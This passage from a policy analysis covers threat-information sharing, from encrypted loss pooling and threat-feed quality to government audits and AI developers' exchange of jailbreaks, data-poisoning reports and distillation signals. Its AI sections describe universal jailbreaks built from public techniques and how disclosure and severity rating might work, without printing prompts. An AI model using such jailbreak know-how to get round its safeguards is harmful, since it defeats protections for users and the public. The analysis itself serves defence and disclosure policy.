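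In an older method, the parties pass a running total round a circle. *A Distributed k-Secure Sum Protocol for Secure Multi-Party Computations* (2010) illustrates it with four parties that hold 10, 8, 7 and 15. If the starter adds a secret 30 to its 10, the parties pass on 40, 48, 55 and 70 in turn, and the starter subtracts 30 to get the total, 40. But the neighbours of the party holding 7 can work out its figure by comparing the 48 that one sent it with the 55 that the other received from it. To prevent this, the paper proposes that the parties first split their figures and exchange the pieces.

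Researchers at MIT used a related technique, homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on numbers while they remain encrypted. *SCRAM* (de Castro, Lo and colleagues, 2020) presents their system for measuring which security failures cost companies the most. Seven large companies took part, with average revenues of $24 billion, according to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*. Each encrypted a description of its defences and a list of its losses over two years. A server combined the lists without being able to read them, and nobody could see the result until every company had applied its key.

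Three kinds of failure in the 50 incidents each cost the group more than $1 million: failing to stop malware, letting attackers communicate through unauthorised ports (numbered network entry points), and managing security logs badly. Every company said it had blocked unauthorised ports, so a survey of defences alone would have missed the problem that the loss data revealed.

Dark Reading's *Multiparty Encryption Allows Companies to Solve Security-Data Conundrum* gives slightly different figures, six companies and 49 incidents, and attributes almost $6 million of losses to poor log management. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (Trocoso-Pastoriza, Mermoud and colleagues, 2022) reports that one company had formatted its data wrongly, which may explain the difference. Either sample is too small to show which defences are worth their price. Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures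 cost companies the most* reports that many other companies were interested but wanted to see the first results before contributing.

The MIT group later surveyed local governments. *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters* (Weitzner, 2024) reports that the 84 participants rated themselves at 84 out of 100 for backups but only 21 for incident response. Routine use of such methods still seems rare. Trocoso-Pastoriza and colleagues, some of whom work for a company in this business, mention a pilot among British financial institutions. The 2025 Canadian work was tested on past logs, and the prototype in a recent student thesis by Cordova Niewold ran on synthetic data. As of December 2026, no AI developer appears to have announced an exchange of this kind.

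### Checking a warhead without seeing its design

Sometimes a party needs to prove a single fact to a rival. Suppose a treaty requires a state to dismantle nuclear warheads. An inspector must confirm that the object in a container is a warhead, but the host won't let him learn how it is built. A machine could measure the object and show only a green or red light. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification*, object that such "information barriers" make the equipment complicated and hard to certify. The host must be sure the machine leaks no secrets, and the inspector must be sure nobody has rigged it.

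*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (*Nature*, 2014) proposes an alternative that borrows an idea from cryptography. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party shows that a claim is valid without revealing anything else (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015). Here, the claim is that an object matches a reference warhead. Neutrons pass through the object to an array of detectors, where they leave bubbles that can be counted. Normally the counts would form a picture of the object's design.

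To prevent this, the host secretly preloads the detectors with bubbles in a negative image of the reference warhead. Suppose the target is 5,000 bubbles in every detector. The host loads 4,000 into a detector behind a thick part of the warhead, where the beam would add only 1,000, and 2,000 into one behind a thinner part, where the beam would add 3,000. A genuine warhead brings every detector to about 5,000, so the inspector sees a uniform result. If material is missing, more neutrons get through and some counts come out too high.

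A dishonest host might load the detectors so that a fake would pass. The host must therefore prepare two arrays, and the inspector decides at random which to use on the reference warhead and which on the object. If the host has loaded one array for a fake, the inspector has a 50% chance of using it on the reference warhead and seeing an uneven pattern. Over five rounds, the chance of catching the host is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%. Glaser and Goldston (2015) call this 95% confidence.

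Glaser and colleagues tested the idea in computer simulations. Philippe and colleagues later showed that it works on physical objects, according to Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging*. The test can't establish that the reference warhead is genuine, so inspectors might have to pick one at random from a missile in service. If an honest host aligns the object badly, the counts don't cancel out and may reveal part of the design.

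### False inputs and revealing answers

Encryption protects a company's data but doesn't ensure that the data is true. Freudiger and colleagues assume that participants are "honest-but-curious", meaning they follow the procedure and supply correct data but may try to learn more from the messages they receive. *Reduce to the Max* (2011), on adding up figures from many networks, makes the same assumption. Suppose Birch reports a loss of $50 million instead of $1 million. The total becomes $61 million, and Alder and Cedar believe that the average loss is about $20 million. Birch subtracts the $49 million it added and gets the true average of $4 million.

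Birch can add addresses it has never seen to the list it submits for comparison. If it wants to know whether a certain law firm is working for Alder, it can include the firm's address and check for a match. Arpaci and colleagues acknowledge that even protocols designed to withstand active cheating remain vulnerable to this. An auditor could certify each list against the original logs, but would then have to read those logs, which the comparison is meant to avoid.

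Repeated queries can also reveal the underlying data. If Birch learns that 40 of its addresses match Alder's, then adds one address and gets 41 matches, it knows that Alder has the new address. Totals have the same weakness. If twelve banks publish their combined losses for a year and eleven of them then publish a total for the same year without Alder, anyone can find Alder's loss by subtracting the second total from the first. Participants can limit the number of queries and refuse to recalculate a total for almost the same group.

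Even a single accurate total may reveal a company's confidential data. If only one company lost money through a particular failure, the total for that failure is its loss. In *Advancing SCRAM*, a 2024 MIT thesis, Magrefty used linear programming to show that SCRAM's totals could reveal sensitive information about individual companies. A common remedy, differential privacy, adds random noise to the results, but in a group of seven, the noise needed to hide one company can be large enough to make the result useless. Magrefty proposes methods for small groups, such as turning figures into yes-or-no questions that companies sometimes answer at random.

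The participants must also agree on data formats in advance. If Alder records a domain as "www.example.com" and Birch records it as "example.com", the hashes differ and the banks miss the match. With readable data, an analyst can fix such errors. Freudiger and colleagues removed invalid addresses and discarded more than 600,000 contributors before their experiment, which they could do only because they could read the logs. Troncoso-Pastoriza and colleagues take their data from MISP, a threat-sharing platform that supplies a common format. A common format doesn't help with text that attackers can reword, such as an invoice's subject line or a prompt that defeats a chatbot's safeguards, because exact matching fails when one word changes.

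### The obstacles that remain

These methods let Alder compare its logs with others' without trusting a hub's staff with them. They also make it easier to meet Europe's strict necessity test for sharing personal data, because the banks disclose only the matches. Under American law, it is uncertain whether sending addresses in disguised form counts as sharing them. This matters because most addresses in Alder's logs are harmless and so are not threat indicators under the 2015 Act.

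An intelligence agency could compare its secret list with Birch's logs in the same way. Birch would learn only which addresses on the list had already contacted it, not the whole list. But each match would still reveal a secret address, so officials would have to approve the disclosure as they would a tear-line. A match also doesn't show who was using the machine.

Encryption can strengthen or weaken the incentive to share. In the repeated exchange between Alder and Birch, it lowers s, the cost of giving a report. It may also lower q, the chance that a bank notices when the other withholds, because neither can read what the other contributes. In the earlier example, with b = 10, s = 5 and q = 0.25, sharing required a discount factor of at least 0.8. If encryption cuts s to 2 and q to 0.1, the minimum falls to about 0.71, and sharing becomes easier to sustain. If q drops to 0.05 instead, the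 minimum rises to about 0.83, and sharing becomes harder to sustain than it was with readable reports.

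## Measuring whether sharing improves defence

An exchange can be lawful, private and stable without stopping an attack. Suppose Birch has belonged to a hub for a year and its board asks whether membership was worth the fee. Its security chief could answer with any of four measures. The figures in this table are invented.

| Measure | What Birch might report | Why it could mislead the board |
|---|---|---|
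| How much members share | The hub sent 2 million indicators | Most may be old, wrong or irrelevant to a bank |
| How accurate and timely the material is | 95% were malicious, and half arrived within a day | Birch may not have used them |
| Whether recipients act | Birch blocked 300 addresses within an hour of a warning | The attackers may already have moved to other servers |
| Whether fewer attacks succeed | Birch had one serious breach, down from two | Luck or a new firewall could explain the change |

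The board cares most about successful attacks, but hubs tend to publish the number of indicators because they can count those automatically and at almost no cost.

### A thousand false alarms a day

Suppose Birch's network handles a million connections a day, of which 10 are malicious. Birch checks each connection against a feed, a regularly updated list of indicators. The feed catches 8 of the 10 malicious connections and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other 999,990. Birch therefore gets about 1,000 false alarms a day along with 8 correct alerts, so fewer than 1 alert in 100 is real.

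By Bayes' rule, an alert multiplies the odds that a connection is malicious by 800 (80% divided by 0.1%), raising them from about 1:100,000 to only 1:125.

If an analyst needs five minutes to check each alert, Birch needs more than ten people working full days. It could instead block every flagged connection automatically, but that would cut off about 1,000 harmless connections a day, some of them from customers. Now suppose the hub offers two other feeds, one with twice as many indicators and one with only those that an analyst has checked.

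| Feed | Attacks caught, out of 10 | False alarms a day | Alerts that are real | Checking time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% | 84 hours |
| Twice the size | 9 | 2,000 | 0.4% | 167 hours |
| Checked | 6 | 20 | 23% | About 2 hours |

A hub that wanted to maximise volume would choose the doubled feed. Birch would probably choose the checked feed, even though it misses four attacks, because its staff could investigate every alert. With the doubled feed, they would have to ignore most alerts, and might well ignore the real ones.

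### What researchers found in the feeds

In the most thorough public study of feeds, *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2019), Li, Dunn and colleagues collected 47 feeds of internet addresses and 8 feeds of file fingerprints every hour from December 2017 to July 2018. Some feeds were free, some were commercial, and others came from Facebook's ThreatExchange, a closed platform where hundreds of companies shared threat data.

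The feeds overlapped little. Among addresses that scan the internet for weaknesses, 73% appeared in only one feed. For addresses that try to guess passwords, the figure was 88%, and for the other four kinds of threat it was over 97%. Low overlap could mean that each feed covers a different part of a very large problem, or that many entries are wrong.

Li and colleagues measured coverage against an independent record of attacks from a network telescope, a block of more than 16 million mostly unused internet addresses. Ordinary users have no reason to contact these addresses, so a computer that contacts many of them in a few minutes is probably scanning. Over three months the telescope recorded about 20.7 million scanning addresses, and all the scanning feeds together listed less than 2% of them. The feeds listed only about 10% of even the scanners that had contacted at least 10,000 telescope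 addresses in a day.

This is less bad for defenders than it sounds, because scanning is common and often harmless, and a bank gains little from a complete list of scanners. The telescope can't measure how well feeds cover a targeted attack like the one on Alder, because a group that emails invoices to twelve banks has no reason to contact unused addresses.

The feeds were also late. The median delay after the telescope first detected an address was one to three days for all but one of the scanning feeds that Li and colleagues could time, and almost nine days for the other. Some addresses would be useless to a defender by then.

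Nobody has a complete list of harmless addresses, so Li and colleagues looked for obvious mistakes. Thirty-three of the 47 feeds contained at least one address that nobody could have reached in the previous week. Some listed addresses belonging to GitHub, Dropbox or Bing, and a company that blocked those automatically would soon get complaints from its staff. Larger feeds were not consistently more accurate or faster than smaller ones. Data from 2016 for 43 of the feeds showed a similar pattern, although many feeds had changed greatly in size.

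The ThreatExchange data shows how hard it is to judge what companies share. The exchange's main malware feed held 944,257 file fingerprints, almost none of which appeared in the other seven feeds. Li and colleagues looked up a sample of 80,000 on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with more than 70 antivirus products. About half matched files in VirusTotal's records that no product had flagged as malicious. These might be false alarms, or attacks on Facebook's users that antivirus companies had missed. An exchange should supply information about such missed attacks, but they can't be distinguished from false alarms by the numbers alone.

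Expensive feeds have the same problem. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading commercial providers with each other and with four large free feeds, and found almost no overlap. Even for 22 attacker groups that both providers claimed to track, the average overlap was 2.5% to 4.0%. When both providers did list an indicator, one listed it a month after the other on average.

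We can use this overlap to estimate each provider's coverage, with a method biologists use to count fish. If both providers drew their indicators at random from everything a group used, the share of one provider's list that also appeared on the other's would estimate the other's coverage. An overlap of 4% would then mean that a provider had roughly 4% of the group's indicators. The providers don't draw at random, because they have different customers and see different attacks, so their true coverage could be much higher. But with an overlap this low, it is hard to believe that either sees most of what a group does.

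### Sharing by volunteers during the pandemic

When criminals began to exploit fear of COVID-19 in 2020, thousands of security specialists joined the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer group that published a free list of malicious internet domains. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman and Le Pochat (2022) followed the group to see whether such a large collaboration found threats that others had missed.

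Much of the coalition's list came from sources that the industry already had. The coalition checked submissions automatically against VirusTotal, which kept false alarms low. But the check also rejected many domains that members had found themselves, because antivirus products didn't yet flag them. As a result, the list drifted towards ordinary phishing, and only a few per cent of it concerned the pandemic.

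That small part was the most valuable because a larger share of it was new. Existing abuse-detection systems had already identified 58.4% of all the domains when the coalition listed them, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. A specialised community may therefore add more than a general one, even if it shares much less. The result also shows that a strict quality check based on what others already know will reject some of the newest discoveries.

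*Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) extends these findings to richer data, about 6 million items from public sources in the STIX format that hubs use. Sharing had grown, but nearly all of the data still consisted of file fingerprints and web addresses, and hardly any indicators came with a rule for detecting an attack. Web addresses usually appeared promptly and file fingerprints much later. So although the format has improved since 2019, most contributors use little of what it offers. Private hubs, which the study did not cover, may do better.

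### Whether recipients use what they get

*A different cup of TI?* also draws on interviews with 14 security professionals who paid for commercial feeds. Low volume and poor coverage bothered them less than the researchers had expected. They mainly wanted to save their analysts' time, and judged providers more by informal impressions than by statistics.

This makes sense if a security team's attention is scarce. A two-page report explaining one group's methods can be more useful to Birch than a million addresses. But informal impressions can keep a bad feed in use, because analysts rarely learn about the attacks it missed. Fourteen people are also too few to show how common these views are.

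Many companies seem to get less from threat intelligence feeds than they hope. TechTarget cites a 2019 survey by the Ponemon Institute in which 85% of companies considered threat intelligence important but only 41% said they used it effectively to reduce risk. The survey is old and relies on companies' assessments of themselves.

A hub can measure action more directly by asking members how long they took to block an address, whether they found it in their logs, and whether they removed the block because it was a mistake. Birch's "sighting" of the false invoice gives the hub some of this information. If only 3 of 100 members report back, though, the hub doesn't know whether the other 97 found nothing or never looked.

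### Why fewer attacks are hard to prove

None of these studies measured whether recipients suffered fewer successful attacks. Li and colleagues explain that they would have needed deep access to companies' security operations to see what staff did with each feed and what happened next. Companies rarely grant such access, and there are other difficulties as well.

Comparing members of a hub with non-members would probably give a misleading estimate of how much sharing helps. Banks that join tend to be larger and to spend more on security, which makes sharing look more effective than it is, though they may also attract more attackers, which has the opposite effect. A bank that receives good warnings will discover attacks it would otherwise have missed, so its incident count may rise as its security improves. And if Alder's warning leads a hosting company to shut down the group's server, banks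 outside the hub benefit too, which reduces the measured difference between members and non-members.

A credible study would start with banks that all want to join an information-sharing hub. The hub would choose half at random to begin in January and admit the others a year later. An outside investigator would count serious breaches in both groups by the same definition, without relying on what each bank noticed. Because the order was random, the two groups should differ only in their access to the hub.

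Such a trial has to be large because serious breaches are rare. Suppose 5% of banks would suffer one in a year without the hub, and membership would halve that to 2.5%. By a standard formula, the trial would need about 900 banks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The United States has enough banks for this, but few other sectors do. The hub would also have to deny urgent warnings to half the banks in the trial, and its directors might refuse. It could instead send every bank the urgent warnings and delay only the routine feed, but the trial would then measure only the effect of the routine feed.

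Li and colleagues suggest a cheaper method, in which a company records all traffic in and out of its network, investigates its own incidents thoroughly, and then checks which of them a feed would have caught and how many false alarms it would have raised. Birch could do this with last year's logs. It would learn which incidents the feed could have prevented, but not whether its staff would have acted in time.

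### Nine years of Automated Indicator Sharing

The longest public record of an exchange comes from Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), the free service that CISA runs under the 2015 Act. Participants send indicators to a government server, which passes them to the others within moments. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, gives these figures:

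| Year | Participants | Of which federal | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 104 | 30 | Not given |
| 2017 | 188 | 33 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 33 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 45 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 52 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 21 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 18 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 17 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 18 | 10.3 million |

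The volume of indicators shared is a poor measure of the programme's health. Half the participants left in 2021, but volume fell by only 18%. It then collapsed in 2022, when one federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped sharing them. In 2024 it rose almost tenfold, mainly because a single cybersecurity platform had joined in March. That platform supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection for all participants and 83% of those in the federal collection.

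Even the rise to 10.3 million is probably exaggerated. The total adds the collections together, and the new company contributed about 4.4 million indicators to each, almost certainly the same ones counted twice. Without that company, the total would have been about 1.5 million, a modest improvement on 2023. AIS costs about $1 million a month to run. If it cost the same in 2023, the cost per indicator fell from about $11 to little more than $1 in a year, which a manager with a volume target could have reported as a major success.

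Earlier totals are uncertain for another reason. DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) could not confirm CISA's figures for 2019 and 2020. CISA's staff had no direct access to the databases and had lost their reporting tool in 2018 because of staff shortages. The documents they gave the auditors were incomplete and contradicted one another.

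There is less evidence on quality. For the 2022 audit, the inspector general's staff interviewed eight participants, who generally said that the information was not consistently useful. Most indicators lacked the context needed to act on them, such as why an address was suspicious or whether it still was, and some were false alarms. CISA expanded its list of known harmless addresses and in March 2022 launched a new version of AIS, which attaches a score showing whether other sources support an indicator.

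Participants were more positive in the 2025 audit, but only 10 of the 135 that the auditors approached replied, and none was a federal agency. Organisations that found AIS useless may already have left the programme. The auditors also judged that CISA had shared indicators promptly and adequately, but they examined only 34 of the 11.3 million from 2023 and 2024, and they described this sample as random in one place and hand-picked in another. CISA officials told them that AIS was not designed to record whether anyone used an indicator or found it useful, so the programme has no data of its own on the two measures that matter most to a defender.

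In the audits, the inspector general blames the decline in participation mainly on CISA doing too little to recruit and keep participants. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* also reported this fault from the 2024 audit. An earlier inspector general, John Roth, had already asked for more outreach, according to Security Magazine. CISA's officials also described problems that better recruitment wouldn't solve. Small organisations lacked the staff to prepare indicators, many security products supported the latest sharing formats poorly, and recipients struggled to pick out what mattered to their own sector. Some federal agencies didn't want their data to reach everyone in the programme.

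The number of participants somewhat understates the reach of AIS, because ISACs and commercial products pass its indicators on to others. No annual count for 2025 or 2026 appears to be public. CISA told the inspector general that it would finish weighing the costs and benefits of AIS by 30 June 2026, but it does not seem to have published a result.

### Six weeks without the 2015 Act

The Act's first lapse, from 1 October to 12 November 2025, looks like a natural experiment. If legal protection makes companies share, they should have shared less without it. CyberScoop reported that, before the lapse, private-sector groups and security professionals were "sounding alarms" about what would happen. Many of them wanted Congress to renew the Act. Their warnings deserve attention because their lawyers know what makes clients nervous, but the warnings were predictions, so they can't show whether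 sharing fell.

No published data shows whether sharing fell during the lapse. The inspectors general issued their latest joint review in December 2025, a month after the lapse ended, but it covered only 2023 and 2024. Even a later review with annual totals would be little help, because one new company can add almost 9 million to a year's count, which would hide a six-week dip among the others.

Daily figures would be better, but a fall in messages to the government that October could have had causes other than the Act's lapse. The federal government shut down on the day the Act lapsed and reopened on the day the Act returned, and the Department of Homeland Security had planned to send about two-thirds of CISA's staff home. The Multi-State ISAC lost the last of its federal funding the night before the lapse.

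A hub with members in several countries could separate some of the possible causes of a fall in reporting. In an invented example, its American members sent 1,000 reports a week in September and 700 during the lapse, a fall of 30%. Its European members, whom the Act never protected, went from 500 to 450, a fall of 10%. If the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the lapse and the shutdown together account for the extra 20 percentage points in the American fall. The hub could then repeat the comparison using only reports that companies sent to one another and not to the government, because the shutdown should have affected those much less.

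A small effect wouldn't prove that the Act is unnecessary. Companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the law within weeks, perhaps with retroactive protection, and they might behave differently if it lapsed permanently. The hubs have the daily counts needed for this comparison, and the larger ones could publish them as weekly totals without identifying any member.

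## Sharing threat information among AI developers

The six companies in the Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have run their own exchange under a voluntary agreement since March 2025. The agreement covers some information that two banks would never need to share. Outsiders know even less about the exchange's results than about those of Automated Indicator Sharing.

### What the members agreed to

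The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information:

| Kind | Examples | What Alder would have |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards, and data poisoning, which corrupts what a model learns | The flaw in the remote-access software |
| Threats | Attackers who try to break into or manipulate models, their methods and their indicators | The group's server and habits |
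| Capabilities of concern | A model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, to carry out cyberattacks or to act on its own | Nothing comparable |

The Forum kept the scope narrow so that the people who work on these dangers could talk to one another without sorting through other material. A chatbot that gives biased loan advice would presumably be outside that scope.

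The Frontier Model Forum says members may use the information they receive for nine purposes, all concerned with safety or security. They can improve their safeguards, monitoring and incident plans, look for the same flaw in their own systems, design tests and write internal policies. They can also do safety research and create artificial training data to close known safety gaps. Limits on that last use are hard to enforce. If a developer trains its model to refuse a rival's collection of hacking prompts, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has also used the collection to make the model better at hacking. The Forum's public descriptions of the arrangement don't mention audits or penalties for misuse, though the contract may include both.

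The members' lawyers spent about a year defining the scope and the legal protections. The Forum says its legal and technical systems protect intellectual property and ensure compliance with antitrust law. But in June 2026 its executive director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee that companies still need clear guidance on what antitrust and export control law allow them to share (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Export controls can restrict sending technical information to foreigners, so a detailed account of how a model attacks networks might need a licence. He also wanted to know when the public could obtain information that companies volunteer to agencies. His requests suggest that some members' lawyers were still unsure whether certain messages were allowed 15 months after signing.

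Before the agreement, the Forum had tried an easier kind of sharing. When Anthropic was publishing research on jailbreaks and OpenAI was publishing reports on attackers, the Forum briefed researchers at the other companies on the main lessons. As in the Cyber Threat Alliance's early-sharing programme, those publishing the work gave up little by sharing it.

### A first year without figures

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* adds that the Forum had used the agreement to develop guidance and test questions for "dual-use" prompts in biology and cybersecurity, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. In May the Forum said that sharing had led to concrete safety and security improvements at member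 companies.

The Forum didn't say how many reports were shared, what kinds they were or what recipients did with them. Meserole's testimony didn't include these details either, and the Forum doesn't appear to have published them since. The six companies might have exchanged thousands of reports or a handful. The sharing of jailbreak collections is encouraging, because a collection may show rivals where a company's own safeguards failed, and sharing one therefore takes much more trust than sharing a file fingerprint.

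In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) ask for public information on how much members use the channel. A count alone would have the same weaknesses as the indicator totals that cybersecurity hubs publish. The Forum could instead report how many of the jailbreaks members received also worked on their own models, and how many days members took to block them. A yearly total for all six companies would avoid showing which one had the weakest safeguards.

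### When the flaw is in a model

Much of cybersecurity practice works for AI developers without change. If an intruder steals files from one developer, the others can block the server that received the files, as Birch would. But jailbreaks and capability results need different handling.

The maker of Alder's remote-access software can fix its flaw with one patch. A jailbreak, by contrast, may work on models from several developers, because the models learned in similar ways from similar text. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Gleave, who runs the testing organisation FAR.AI, report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of harmful request, in two of four leading models. The research combined simple techniques that were already public, so attackers could presumably have done the same.

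A jailbreak may also have no quick fix. Google, which leaves jailbreaks out of its programme for reporting flaws, says that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Both could be right about different jailbreaks. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can protect every user as soon as it has a defence, whereas Microsoft's customers must install each fix. But the developer can't change copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

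Results about a model's capabilities are commercially sensitive, unlike the address of a malicious server. Suppose a developer finds that its unreleased model can break into a company's network without human help. Its competitors need to know that such attacks are coming. But if the developer shares the result, they also learn that it is ahead of them and that the result is achievable, which might change where they put their own researchers. Even under a rule that limits the information to safety purposes, they would still know both facts when planning their research.

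Collections of attack prompts are dangerous to share because anyone who steals them can use the jailbreaks they contain. A criminal would gain almost nothing from stealing a list of malicious addresses. Prompt collections are therefore more like the proof-of-concept files that Microsoft stopped sending to some partners.

| Cybersecurity practice | How developers could adapt it |
|---|---|
| Send indicators automatically | Keep it for malicious servers and fraudulent accounts |
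| Tell the maker of the product first | Tell every developer whose model may have the flaw, at the same time |
| Publish the details once the maker has fixed the flaw | Publish a general description and hold back the working prompts |
| Give trusted partners proof-of-concept files | Keep the prompts on one secure server where members can train and test their filters |
| Describe the finding in full | Send the test without the sender's score, so that recipients can try it on their own models |

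If a developer shares a test without its score, competitors learn what to check, but neither they nor anyone else learns how soon a dangerous model will arrive. A developer that plans to release such a model next month may have to reveal more to the people who will defend against the model.

### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Security teams use CVSS, a system that scores software flaws from 0 to 10, to help decide which to fix first. In November 2026 the Forum published a draft equivalent for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3: how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily attackers can use it and how easily they can find it. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then.

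These ratings go out of date faster than CVSS scores. In July Anthropic proposed a similar scale and illustrated it with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in Log4j. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. A hub that passes on a rating should therefore include the date the rating was made.

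Leaking a jailbreak can also raise its severity rating. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak gets no points for discoverability if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted reporter keeps it secret, and full points if it is public. A careless information-sharing hub could therefore raise the severity of the jailbreaks it holds.

Developers have reasons to understate the severity of their own flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticize companies for grading reports against unpublished criteria and boasting that their models withstood outside testing. A high rating can also do a developer far more harm than embarrassment. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that an alleged jailbreak led the US government to shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. With that in mind, a company may hesitate to send competitors a report marked "critical". A common scale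 would make dishonest ratings easier to spot, but outside experts would have to apply it to at least some of the reports.

### Cooperation against copying

Developers often train a "student" model on the answers of their own stronger "teacher" model to make a smaller, cheaper version of it. Adversarial distillation is training a student on the answers of somebody else's model, on a large scale and against the owner's terms of service.

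Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all published warnings in February 2026 about the copying of AI models. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. In April, Bloomberg reported that the three American companies had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect such copying by Chinese competitors.

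Sharing helps because a copier can spread its work across several developers. Suppose it opens 300 accounts with each of three developers, and each account sends no more queries than an ordinary business customer would. The developers might not notice. But if one discovers that its 300 accounts connect through the same servers and tells the other two, they can search their own records for those servers. This is ordinary indicator sharing, and fraudulent accounts fit the agreement's definition of a threat, which includes unauthorised access to models.

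It is harder to say whether the purpose fits. Meserole gives two security reasons for fighting distillation, both based on the fact that a student model can acquire the teacher model's abilities without its safeguards. Foreign rivals could use the copied abilities to build better models, which their governments' hackers could then use against the United States. If a copier releases its model openly, criminals anywhere can use it without a company monitoring them.

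The second reason is stronger, but it applies to any capable model released without adequate safeguards, copied or not. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Meta have all released models that anyone can download. A hospital that fixes its software is safer whichever model an attacker uses, so Meserole also claims too much when he says that efforts to secure critical infrastructure will be ineffective unless the country also tackles distillation.

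The companies also have a commercial motive to stop copiers, which avoid much of the cost of research and can take sales by charging less. Antitrust law is a concern here because three competitors are acting together against others. Telling a rival that certain accounts are fraudulent is much like telling it about a malicious server. Agreeing never to serve a named Chinese developer, or to make all three companies' models less informative so that they are harder to copy, would look much more like a boycott or an agreement to lower quality.

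The Forum responds that distillation is a security threat and that its procedures comply with antitrust law. But Meserole told Congress that guidance on distillation would be "especially valuable", and the 2015 Act may not protect these messages either. Until the companies get that guidance, they would be safer sharing only the technical signs of fraud and deciding separately whom to block.

If the Forum's members would share the same information about a small American company that copied a model and kept all its original safeguards, they are probably protecting their business, which the agreement was not written to do.

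### Two government channels

The AI-ISAC that the AI Action Plan proposed in July 2025 would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector. The plan made the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the White House's cyber office responsible for setting it up. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, said that agencies were reviewing a draft memo with several options. He wanted to get the centre right so that the industry wouldn't later create "a separate, parallel group", Cybersecurity Dive reported. The industry already had a separate group, the Forum, whose members had signed their agreement four months before the plan was published. By early December 2026 the government did not appear to have launched the centre.

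IT-ISAC, the ISAC for information technology companies, opposes creating a separate one for AI. Its paper *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that phishing has no ISAC of its own. It adds that the government can already send intelligence about AI threats to the existing centres. Meserole also argues for building on existing channels. IT-ISAC and Meserole's organisation each run one of the channels they recommend. Their argument is convincing for a bank that receives a false invoice written by AI, because the bank's own ISAC can handle it. It is weaker for jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities, which an electricity company's security team cannot fix.

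The White House moved faster on software flaws that AI discovers, announcing the clearinghouse now called Gold Eagle in mid-July, six weeks after President Trump's order of 2 June (number 14409). Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that one aim is to keep AI developers and providers of essential services from duplicating one another's searches for flaws. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said developers of open models were taking part but did not name them.

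The Gold Eagle clearinghouse supplements CISA's existing disclosure platform, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Anyone who finds a flaw by traditional means should keep reporting it directly to that platform. Gold Eagle handles flaws that models find in other people's software. A jailbreak is a flaw in the model itself, so Gold Eagle isn't a substitute for the Forum.

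A developer should find out which agencies will read its reports, because published accounts differ. Insurance Journal lists the NSA but not CISA among the agencies Trump told to set up the group, while Mondaq names CISA as one of the group's managers.

CISA's position has also become less clear. It already receives reports of attacks from infrastructure operators, and the White House's AI task force wants more such reports, but the administration has left CISA out of public discussions of the task force. Experts interviewed for *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said the group could struggle without CISA.

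### The plan for a standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to create another organisation, a standards body for AI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed one with US government backing in July 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). He compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on such a body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

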